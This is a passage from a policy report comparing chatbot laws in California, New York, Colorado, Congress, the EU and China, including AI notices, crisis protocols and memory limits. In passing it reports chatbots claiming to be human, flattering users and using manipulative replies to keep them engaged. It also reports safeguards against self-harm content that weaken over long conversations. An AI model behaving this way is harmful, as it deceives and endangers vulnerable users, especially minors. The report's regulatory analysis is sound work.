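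State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws, and several have. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed on 14 October 2026. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite its statements to parents, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app, and safeguards that they say users can easily get around. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. These suits are allegations and do not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

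Garcia's deception claim also survived the motion to dismiss, but for a different reason. She alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. Disclosing that the characters were AI might answer that complaint, but it wouldn't help a company accused of hiding what it knew about its safeguards.

The FTC has also received complaints about companion chatbots. Mills describes a 67-page complaint that three organisations filed in January 2025 against Luka, the maker of Replika, alleging faked testimonials and designs that exploited vulnerable users. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it.

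In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still matter in a later case, because they would record what each company had measured and what it had chosen to disclose.

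In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Replika and Anthropic, about what they called sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked for independent audits, published timetables for responding to such outputs, and direct notice to users who had been exposed to potentially harmful replies, much as companies notify customers of a data breach. Such a warning would come after the event and be based on what the chatbot had written, so it wouldn't depend on predicting a tipping point. The letter isn't binding, but a company that received it would have trouble convincing a later jury that it hadn't known about the risk.

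## What do US state laws require chatbots to tell users?

State laws mostly require companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI and where to get help if they mention suicide. Tobey and colleagues found both duties in all 12 state laws they had counted by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

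The laws differ on how often users must see the AI notice. Some require it only at the start of a conversation, while others require it repeatedly or all the time, often with stricter rules for minors. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several other states require this only for minors.

The second duty is to have a crisis protocol, a procedure the company follows when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Most of the laws bar a company from offering a chatbot without one. Several also require the protocol to cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

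Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to escalate their response when the signs of crisis are repeated or severe. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has offered crisis resources, the company must use clinical expertise to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot provides. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly stopped giving referrals at this stage but kept asking about the user's safety. Whether such questions would meet Oregon's requirement presumably depends on what clinicians think of them.

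Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A chatbot that encourages self-harm only after 300 messages is still capable of it, so a company could not safely rely on short tests. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### California's 2025 law

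California's SB 243 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025). It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot because people use it for many purposes beyond these.

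California's law requires a company to tell users that its chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. The law firm suggests companies may want to give the notice anyway, since users can sue. A company could argue that someone like Roose, who knew he was talking to an AI, needed no notice.

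The rules are stricter when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must always tell these users that the chatbot is an AI, and at least every three hours of a continuing interaction it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier version of the bill would have given all users the three-hour reminder that the chatbot isn't human. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments removed that reminder for users not known to be minors, and the bill lost some supporters after those and other changes.

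SB 243 doesn't define "continuing interaction", so a company could argue that the three hours start again whenever a teenager opens a new chat, even if the chatbot remembers the previous one.

Every user must also see a notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The notice doesn't specify any harm, so a parent can't tell whether the concern is sexual content, dependence or suicide, and an adult has no reason to think it applies to them.

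SB 243's crisis protocol comes closest to dealing with safeguard degradation, the weakening of a model's safe behaviour over a conversation or through stored memory. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The statute sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. A company like OpenAI, which has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, could argue that it maintains a protocol and that no protocol works every time. A plaintiff could reply that a procedure known to fail in long conversations isn't a procedure for preventing the content.

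The company must publish "details on the protocol" on its website, but the law doesn't say which details. A page stating that the chatbot refers suicidal users to 988 might be enough, even if it omitted how often the chatbot misses such users and whether the protocol works as well on the 400th message as on the first.

People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. They still have to show that the violation injured them, so the problem of proving that a warning would have helped remains.

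SB 243 does little for adults who aren't suicidal. For example, a man who knows his chatbot is an AI might come to believe, over several weeks of conversation, that they have made a world-changing discovery together. If he never mentions self-harm, the law only requires the operator to tell him that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which protects users under 18. Its official name is Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. It also requires risk assessments and independent audits. Most of the changes a teenager would notice take effect on 1 July 2027.

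The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots earlier that year, then dropped it after child-safety groups criticised both the measure and the process. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

The law requires the company to give an AI notice in a form suited to children and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions". Unlike SB 243, it sets no interval. It also requires "usage reminders" but does not specify how often the child must receive them or what they must include.

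A company must by default limit a child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these limits. Like ChatGPT's break reminder, the limits are triggered by time, but they end the session instead of suggesting that the user stop.

A one-hour limit is short enough to prevent some all-night conversations, but it does less to prevent a long context because a child can return to the same chat. If a teenager sends one message a minute and gets one reply to each, the conversation will contain 360 messages after three hours. That is about as many as Moore, Mock and colleagues added in the test where GPT-5.4 became worse at discouraging self-harm. With a limit of two hours a day, the teenager would reach that number on the second day.

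Under the rules on parental alerts, the company must tell a child whose account is linked to a parent's, in advance, that it may notify the parent if the chatbot detects signs of a risk to the child's safety or well-being. If the company later decides there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm and alerts the parent, it must also tell the child about the alert. OpenAI's published descriptions of its parental alerts don't mention any such message to the teenager.

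The company doesn't always have to alert a parent. It can instead connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. It can also withhold an alert if sending one might expose the child to serious harm, as it might have for Amara, the fictional 14-year-old with an abusive father. Both exceptions are sensible, but parents who know about the alerts may assume they would always get one.

The version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have required the company to notify a parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm. The final law requires notice "as soon as practicable", and only if there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or the company knows of a death or serious self-harm linked to a child's conversations with the chatbot. This change should reduce false alarms but increase the number of missed cases.

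The bill also lost the requirement closest to a risk warning. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an April version that required "age-appropriate risk prompts" along with usage reminders. The phrase was still in the bill in July but isn't in the signed law. The law does require unspecified "disclosures" and protective features related to the risks a company identifies, so a company could warn children about long conversations or choose a different safeguard.

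Finally, the company must publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot responds when it detects a harm. This policy is broader than SB 243's published protocol, which covers only suicide and self-harm. But like that protocol, it doesn't have to state the level of risk that triggers a response.

Children who suffer actual harm from a violation of the notice, default-setting or crisis rules can sue, and so can their parents. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

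### The memory clause

Section 21812(d)(3) of Adam's Law treats the weakening of safeguards as a separate risk. Companies must turn off persistent memory by default, but they can leave it on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if they have "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation of the operator's child safety measures".

The clause gives two examples of suitable guardrails. The company can stop the chatbot from using memory to recall or extend earlier conversations on topics the company considers especially risky for children. Or it can use research-backed technical controls, "including limits on multiturn conversations". California has therefore accepted in a statute that a chatbot's safety measures can weaken as its history with a user grows.

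The law doesn't define "effective". Based on the replay experiments, a company could check its guardrails by sending the same worrying message with and without the stored memories and comparing the replies. If the replies are less safe with the memories, the guardrails aren't working. The test would also create records that a family's lawyers could ask for.

Oddly, the clause doesn't count a stored conversation as persistent memory if a 16- or 17-year-old chooses to continue it and the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. So a company without memory guardrails could still let a 17-year-old return to one very long conversation every day, and the model would read as much of it as fits in its context window. Moore, Mock and colleagues found the decline in GPT-5.4 by lengthening a single conversation, which this exception permits.

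The guardrail requirement also applies to memory that a company provides by default. If a parent turns memory on for a 12-year-old, the clause doesn't expressly require guardrails, although the company would still have to reduce any risks it had identified. A parent would probably expect the younger child to have more protection. The clause also doesn't require the settings page to mention degradation.

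### A gap in the first half of 2027

SB 1119 appears to leave California's minors with fewer protections for six months. Its first section deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors and doesn't delay the deletion. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy, but the new protections don't start until 1 July.

From 1 January to 30 June 2027, then, neither law would require a company to give a known minor the three-hour reminder. A company would have to tell minors that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would think it was human. It would also no longer have SB 243's duty to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. The crisis protocol, the notice about suitability for minors and the right to sue would remain.

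One part of SB 1119 takes effect in January and requires a company to determine its users' ages or apply the law's protections for children to everyone. It's unclear what a company that chose the second option would have to do before July, since the section containing most of those protections explicitly takes effect in July.

The deletion looks like a drafting mistake. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the deletion may have been meant to fix that. Legislators could fix the gap with an urgent bill in January.

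The practical effect may be small, because a company that already has three-hour reminders would gain little by turning them off for half a year, and doing so would look bad in a later lawsuit. Losing the rule on sexual content is probably more serious, since there is little evidence that reminders protect anyone.

### New York: notices for everyone, then a ban for minors

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a company to notify users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The company doesn't have to give the opening notice more than once a day. *New York § 1701* (Counsel Stack, 2026) also requires an AI companion to contain a protocol for detecting and addressing expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

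Unlike SB 243, this law requires the repeated notice for adults even if they already know they are talking to an AI. The notice is identical every time, and it doesn't have to mention breaks or any risk.

The state's second law, S9051B, bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It leaves the 2025 notices in place and requires no new messages to users.

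The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines these as design features that do any of 12 things "at any point" during an interaction. The 12 include producing outputs that promote suicide, suggest that the chatbot has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, encourage secrecy or flatter the user. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service, so it applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

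It also affects adults, because a company can offer the banned features only to users it has verified are not minors. The company can't rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that every user gets the child's version until the company has confirmed they are an adult.

The words "at any point" cover even conversations that start safely. If a chatbot gives 399 sensible replies and encourages self-harm in the 400th, the company can't defend itself by pointing to the earlier replies or by showing that nobody could have predicted the 400th. A company that tests its chatbot only in 15-turn conversations therefore risks liability for later replies it hasn't tested.

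It is less clear whether one bad reply is enough to break the law. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raised this question. If one reply in 1,000 contained something on the banned list, and such replies occurred independently, a conversation with 400 replies would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one. On the strictest reading, even a chatbot that rarely produced banned content would often break the law.

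A company could argue that the ban covers only "design features", and that a stray reply it had tried to prevent isn't one. That seems a reasonable defence for a rare output, but it would be a poor one for a chatbot that reliably becomes more flattering or romantic as conversations lengthen, especially if the company's own tests had shown this. If New York's courts define sycophancy as broadly as Kirgis and colleagues, who counted nearly one instance per turn from GPT-5, OpenAI will have to defend much more than one-off replies.

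Another reason the ban on flattery will be hard to apply is that flattery can be difficult to tell from encouragement. Brinsa repeats the Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be decent encouragement to a child who has just disclosed abuse, or prohibited flattery. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says that the law's vague language could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that it raises free-speech concerns.

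New York also limits chatbots' memory, more bluntly than California does. With minors, a chatbot can't use personal or health information that it got from the user more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to build on a delusion from one day to the next, but it may also disable useful safeguards. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The law might stop the chatbot from taking the allergy into account.

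The same problem could affect ChatGPT's safety summaries. These notes use information about a user's mental health from previous chats, so using them with a New York teenager may well be illegal. California avoided this by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of persistent memory. New York's law has no similar exception. A company might be able to keep a separate detector that alerts human reviewers without giving the chatbot the information, but it would have to argue that the detector isn't part of the companion.

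The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The text doesn't specify whether each reply, each child or each feature counts as a violation. The penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version of the new law, arguing that the 2025 law had been in force for less than six months and that the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it. This objection would be stronger if the new law were about notices. Seeing whether people respond to "you are not communicating with a human" wouldn't help much in deciding whether to ban chatbots from telling children to keep secrets.

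### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, companies must estimate users' ages, tell users that the chatbot is an AI, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Attorney General Phil Weiser also chose to write detailed rules, although the law didn't require him to.

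The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is much more specific about notices than the California or New York statutes. Adults would get a notice that the chatbot is AI in their first interaction of each day, and again whenever they ask whether it is human. They would also get one at least every three hours of continuous interaction, unless the company displays a permanent label. Minors would get the permanent label, in type at least as large as any other text on the screen. For voice products without a screen, the notice to minors would have to be louder than the conversation.

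Under the draft, an interaction also stays continuous despite temporary pauses and can span several chats or chatbot characters, so a teenager who switches from one Character.AI character to another wouldn't restart the three-hour clock. For adults, a company can avoid having to time interactions by choosing the permanent label, though people may stop noticing a label that never changes.

For voice products, the department would also consider whether the company had tested the notices on users, and whether the notices come at meaningful points and support safer decisions. This is a good idea, but it would be more useful if it applied to text notices, which are the kind most people see.

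Colorado's draft comes closest to defining in law when intervention is required. HB 26-1263 requires escalation for "repeated or severe crisis indicators", which the draft defines as signs of suicide or self-harm risk that either recur throughout a user's interactions or indicate heightened risk on an evidence-based measure. Tobey and colleagues list only Oregon and Hawaii as referring to clinical practice or evidence-based methods. However, the draft cites the same term in Colorado's law, and SB 243 also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

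The draft's examples of such measures are mostly clinical screening tools. One is a question from a depression questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. A chatbot could ask users that question directly. Software that only reads what users write would need its own validation. The draft requires any method to have been tested for sensitivity (how many real cases it catches) and specificity (how many harmless cases it correctly leaves alone). An operator would need those figures to tell users how often its interventions are mistaken, but the draft's rule on notices to users doesn't require operators to share them.

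Recurring signs are also hard to detect without some memory of earlier chats. The draft turns memory off by default for minors, but lets companies keep data as long as they need it to meet a safety obligation. Minors themselves could turn memory back on, whereas in California only a parent can. A company serving teenagers in both Colorado and New York would have to look for patterns across conversations in one state while being careful about using the same information in the other.

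Parents who campaigned for the law think it is too weak and object to phrases such as "technically feasible measures" and "reasonable measures" (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). The August draft partly addresses this objection. In judging what is feasible, the department would consider whether other companies already use a safeguard and whether the company could have chosen not to release the product. It would also consider whether the company had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors and checked that they still worked after a model update. The draft doesn't mention checking whether safeguards still work after several hundred messages.

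Business groups, by contrast, want more time. The department published a revised draft on 6 October, which kept the January start date. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least a year after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this statement isn't binding and doesn't define those words. The complaint about timing is fair, because the final rules will appear shortly before companies have to follow them, though companies shouldn't need a year to display the words "This is an AI".

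Colorado's attorney general enforces the law under the state's consumer protection act. In an earlier version, a violation was a deceptive trade practice with a civil penalty of $1,000. New York's maximum is 25 times that amount, though the total in Colorado would depend on how many violations a court counted.

### Does any law require threshold disclosure?

The table lists the main triggers and messages in the three states. The Colorado notices follow the August draft, so their details may change in the final rules.

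| Law | Trigger | Required message | Protected users | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | It is an AI | Everyone | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Access to the platform | Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Everyone | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Everyone | 1 January 2026 |
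| California SB 243 | Every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Known minors | 1 January 2026, apparently ending on 31 December |
| California SB 1119 | Extended interaction | It is an AI, repeated periodically | Under-18s | 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | One hour in a session or two hours in a day | None specified; use stops by default | Under-18s | 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Child's account is linked to a parent's | A parent may be notified of signs of risk | Under-18s with linked accounts | 1 July 2027 |
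| California SB 1119 | Company alerts a parent to an imminent threat | A parent is being notified | Under-18s with linked accounts | 1 July 2027 |
| New York, 2025 law | Start of use, at most daily, and every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human | Everyone | 5 November 2025 |
| New York, 2025 law | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Everyone | 5 November 2025 |
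| New York S9051B | Banned behaviour "at any point" | None | Anyone the company has not found to be an adult | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | First use each day, every three hours (or a permanent label), and when asked | It is an AI | Adults | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Throughout the conversation | It is an AI | Minors | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a company to tell users when or why a chatbot's behaviour may turn harmful. Tobey and colleagues report no such duty in the other nine states. A company could find that its chatbot's behaviour gets much worse after 300 messages, not tell users, and still give every notice in the table.

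The laws do better at telling users when a company will intervene. Adam's Law will require companies to tell some teenagers in advance that a parent may hear about signs of risk. This is a partial threshold disclosure, because it tells the teenager directly what may happen and roughly what would trigger it. The published protocols and safety policies are weaker disclosures because few users will look for them. Adults get no equivalent personal notice that a human may read their messages or that the company may contact the police.

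When California's legislators wrote the memory clause, they knew that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken during a conversation. They required companies to guard against this for some teenagers, but did not require anyone to tell the teenagers or their parents about it.

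## What have the US federal government and other countries proposed or enacted?

No federal bill or foreign law described here requires a company to tell users when its chatbot's behaviour may turn harmful. Members of Congress have introduced several chatbot bills, but none appears to have become law. Since August 2026, the European Union has required a notice that a chatbot is an AI. China's rules go furthest, requiring companies to look for signs of dependence and distress in users and act on them.

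### What the bills in Congress would make a chatbot say

Three federal bills set out notices in some detail. The KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures for children, is the furthest along. It passed the House on 29 June by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Its text, in the Congressional Record (2026), includes a part on chatbots called the SAFE BOTs Act. The second bill, U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026), would ban AI companions for minors. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, as its sponsor's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The third, U.S. Congress' *CHAT Act* (2025), is a House bill from Representative Mike Lawler.

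| Bill | Message | When | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | It is an AI | Start of each conversation | Everyone |
| GUARD Act | It provides no medical, legal, financial or psychological services; consult a professional | Start of each conversation and "at reasonably regular intervals" | Everyone |
| KIDS Act | It is an AI | First interaction, and when asked | Under-17s |
| KIDS Act | How to contact a crisis hotline | When the user brings up suicide | Under-17s |
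| KIDS Act | Take a break | After three uninterrupted hours | Under-17s |
| CHAT Act | The user is not talking to a human | Start of each interaction and every 60 minutes | Everyone |
| CHAT Act | Crisis line details | When a minor expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | The minor and a parent |

The original GUARD Act would have repeated the AI notice every 30 minutes. The committee removed that reminder but kept the repeated notice about professional services. Someone who stays in one conversation for months would see one notice that the chatbot is an AI but many reminders that it isn't a therapist. This may be the right priority, because most people attached to a companion already know it is an AI, while a user who is thinking of stopping psychiatric medication could use a reminder to ask a doctor. The professional services notice is the closest that any of the three bills comes to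 a risk warning, though it doesn't mention that the chatbot's replies may get worse.

The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions, which it defines by how a chatbot behaves. A companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and that either shows persistent affection, takes part in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or presents itself as a character or sentient being. A general assistant might not meet this definition on the first turn but meet it by the 300th if it has started to profess love for the user. Bing's chatbot made roughly this shift in about an hour. A company that offered such an assistant to teenagers would have to keep it from becoming a companion or verify that its users were adults. ChatGPT could well count as a companion simply because people confide in it. Civil liberties groups object that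 the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to kill or injure themselves. The maximum fine is $250,000 per offence. A company would clearly risk prosecution if its own tests showed this happening in long conversations and it released the chatbot to teenagers anyway. The committee narrowed the offence. The original version also protected adults and covered a chatbot that "encourages" suicide, which describes many more of the replies in the lawsuits than "coerces" does.

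### Smaller duties in the KIDS and CHAT Acts

The KIDS Act's chatbot rules are weaker than those in several state laws. Companies would need reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol, but not on self-harm, delusion or emotional dependence. For suicide, the bill requires companies only to provide hotline details. Its break reminder applies after three hours of "continuous and uninterrupted" use, so a teenager who stopped for dinner might restart the count, a gap that Colorado's draft rules close.

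The House bill does more to produce information. The Federal Trade Commission would have a year to publish educational material on the risks and benefits of chatbots, and the National Institutes of Health would run a four-year study of how they affect minors' mental health. Parents can't learn from general material how a particular model behaves after several hundred messages. The study would be valuable, but companies will have replaced the models that children use today long before the results come out.

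The CHAT Act covers only chatbots whose "primary purpose" is companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. That includes Replika but probably not ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case and the seven suits that followed it. The bill would require companies to monitor conversations for suicidal thoughts, but it defines these as thoughts that a minor expresses, so an adult who described a suicide plan would not trigger the duty.

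For minors, by contrast, the CHAT Act sets a very low threshold for intervening. The company would have to inform a parent immediately of "any interaction involving suicidal ideation". California's Adam's Law requires an alert only for a credible and imminent threat, and lets the company withhold it if telling the parent might endanger the child. The CHAT Act has no such exception, so a company would have to alert even the violent father of Amara, the fictional teenager in Common Sense Media's tests. The company also wouldn't have to warn teenagers that it will tell a parent if they confide suicidal thoughts to the chatbot.

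Several other bills focus on parents. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent before a minor could open an account, along with "family accounts" that let parents oversee a child's use (Senate Commerce Committee, *CHATBOT Act One Pager*, 2026). Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from materially assisting suicide (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August, along with three other child-safety bills (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it (Mullin, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, 2026).

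U.S. Congress' *Conversational AI Services Act*, a House bill, is closer to the state laws. It would require companies to display a permanent AI label or repeat the notice every three hours, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Companies would also need a protocol for suicide and self-harm. The SAFE KIDS Act, which two of the CHATBOT Act's sponsors introduced in June, would add independent audits (U.S. Congress' *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act*, 2026). One of its stated aims is to prevent unhealthy emotional dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or engaging in romantic interactions with them (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted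 introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

### Would a federal law override the state laws?

The two bills that have advanced furthest would both leave stricter state protections for minors in place. The KIDS Act would displace a state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly preserves state laws that give minors greater protection. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) calls this a "federal floor". Courts generally find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. California's one-hour session limit for children meets neither test, since a company could enforce it and still have a policy of advising a break after three hours.

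House leaders changed the clause on state laws a week before the vote, in a compromise with Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee. But Mary Graw Leary, a law professor quoted by Roll Call, argues that the bill would shield social media companies in court. That risk looks limited for chatbot companies, because the bill preserves state product liability law. The Raines could still argue that OpenAI failed to warn them. OpenAI could tell a jury that it had followed the federal rules, but following a safety statute usually doesn't settle whether a company was careful enough.

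The GUARD Act also preserves any state law that is "at least as protective" of users. The CHAT Act has no clause on state law, so courts would probably apply the same conflict test.

A separate federal law on AI could override state chatbot laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to replace many of them. The order can't repeal state statutes itself, and the legislation it proposed would not override state child-safety laws. Protections for adults, such as New York's required notice every three hours, are more vulnerable. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House leaders expected the White House to support the KIDS Act, possibly in return for later support for a law overriding state AI rules.

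The main argument for one national rule is that companies would otherwise have to follow different laws in different states. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warns that these differences will complicate compliance without meaningfully protecting children. This argument is weak for notices, since a company can meet most of the rules at once by showing everyone a permanent label. It is much stronger for memory, where New York's limits and Colorado's draft rules push companies toward different designs.

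The Constitution also limits the notices Congress could require. The Congressional Research Service says courts may apply a lenient test when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its product. A notice that says "This is an AI" should pass easily. A warning that long use causes delusions might not, because researchers still disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis or worsen an existing illness. A threshold disclosure could be easier to defend than that warning because it would state facts about the product, such as how often the model failed to discourage self-harm in the company's own 300-message test, or whether employees may read a chat.

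### The European Union

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they know it is an AI, at the latest by their first interaction. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package that delays other parts of the Act, does not change that date.

Article 50 makes an exception if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are talking to an AI. Replika's maker advertises it as an AI friend, so the company might not have to add a notice. Companies also don't have to repeat the notice, so Article 50 requires less of them than New York's 2025 law does.

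Another part of Article 50 requires companies that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A company would therefore have to tell users if its companion chatbot detects distress from their tone of voice, but not if it detects distress only from the words they type. Even then, the company would have to disclose only that the system is in use, not what triggers it or what happens next.

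Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort a person's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

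It is unclear whether a chatbot that gradually becomes sycophantic breaks this ban. Under the Act's introductory text, a regulator need not prove that the provider intended the harm, but would still have to show that the system used a manipulative technique. A safeguard that weakens by accident may not count as one. The replies that companion apps gave to users who tried to leave are easier to call manipulative, but harm would be hard to show, because the most effective reply in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues kept people for only about a minute and a half.

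Under the same introductory text, regulators may not presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. A company could argue that the user's side of a long conversation is such a factor, but each published test showing that its model gets worse as a conversation gets longer makes that argument harder to defend.

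The EU's new Product Liability Directive will also apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, which removes two difficulties American plaintiffs face. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the company presented it, including its labelling and instructions. The directive doesn't require a warning, but a company that knew of a weakness and didn't warn of it would have more trouble defending itself.

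The EU may add rules on companions through the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at manipulative and addictive design. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. In November 2025, Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent, in a non-binding resolution.

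### China

China regulates human-like interactive AI, meaning services that imitate human personality and communication to interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft rules in December 2025. It and four other agencies issued the final interim measures in April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July.

Companies must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and remind them after two hours of continuous use. The draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. If a company detected signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it had to show the user a pop-up reminder that the chatbot's content was AI-generated.

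When this notice is triggered, the company has evidence that the user may be in trouble, yet the notice tells them only what they probably knew on the first day. It may also come at a bad time. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be riskier in conversations about loneliness than in less emotional ones, and a system that detects dependence would tend to flag conversations about loneliness. A message that explained what the system had detected and offered outside help would at least give the user new information.

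The draft was strictest about suicide and self-harm. If a user explicitly said they intended either, it would have required the company to have a human take over the conversation and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final version still requires companies to step in when a user's life is at risk, but it is less clear that an employee must always take over the chat.

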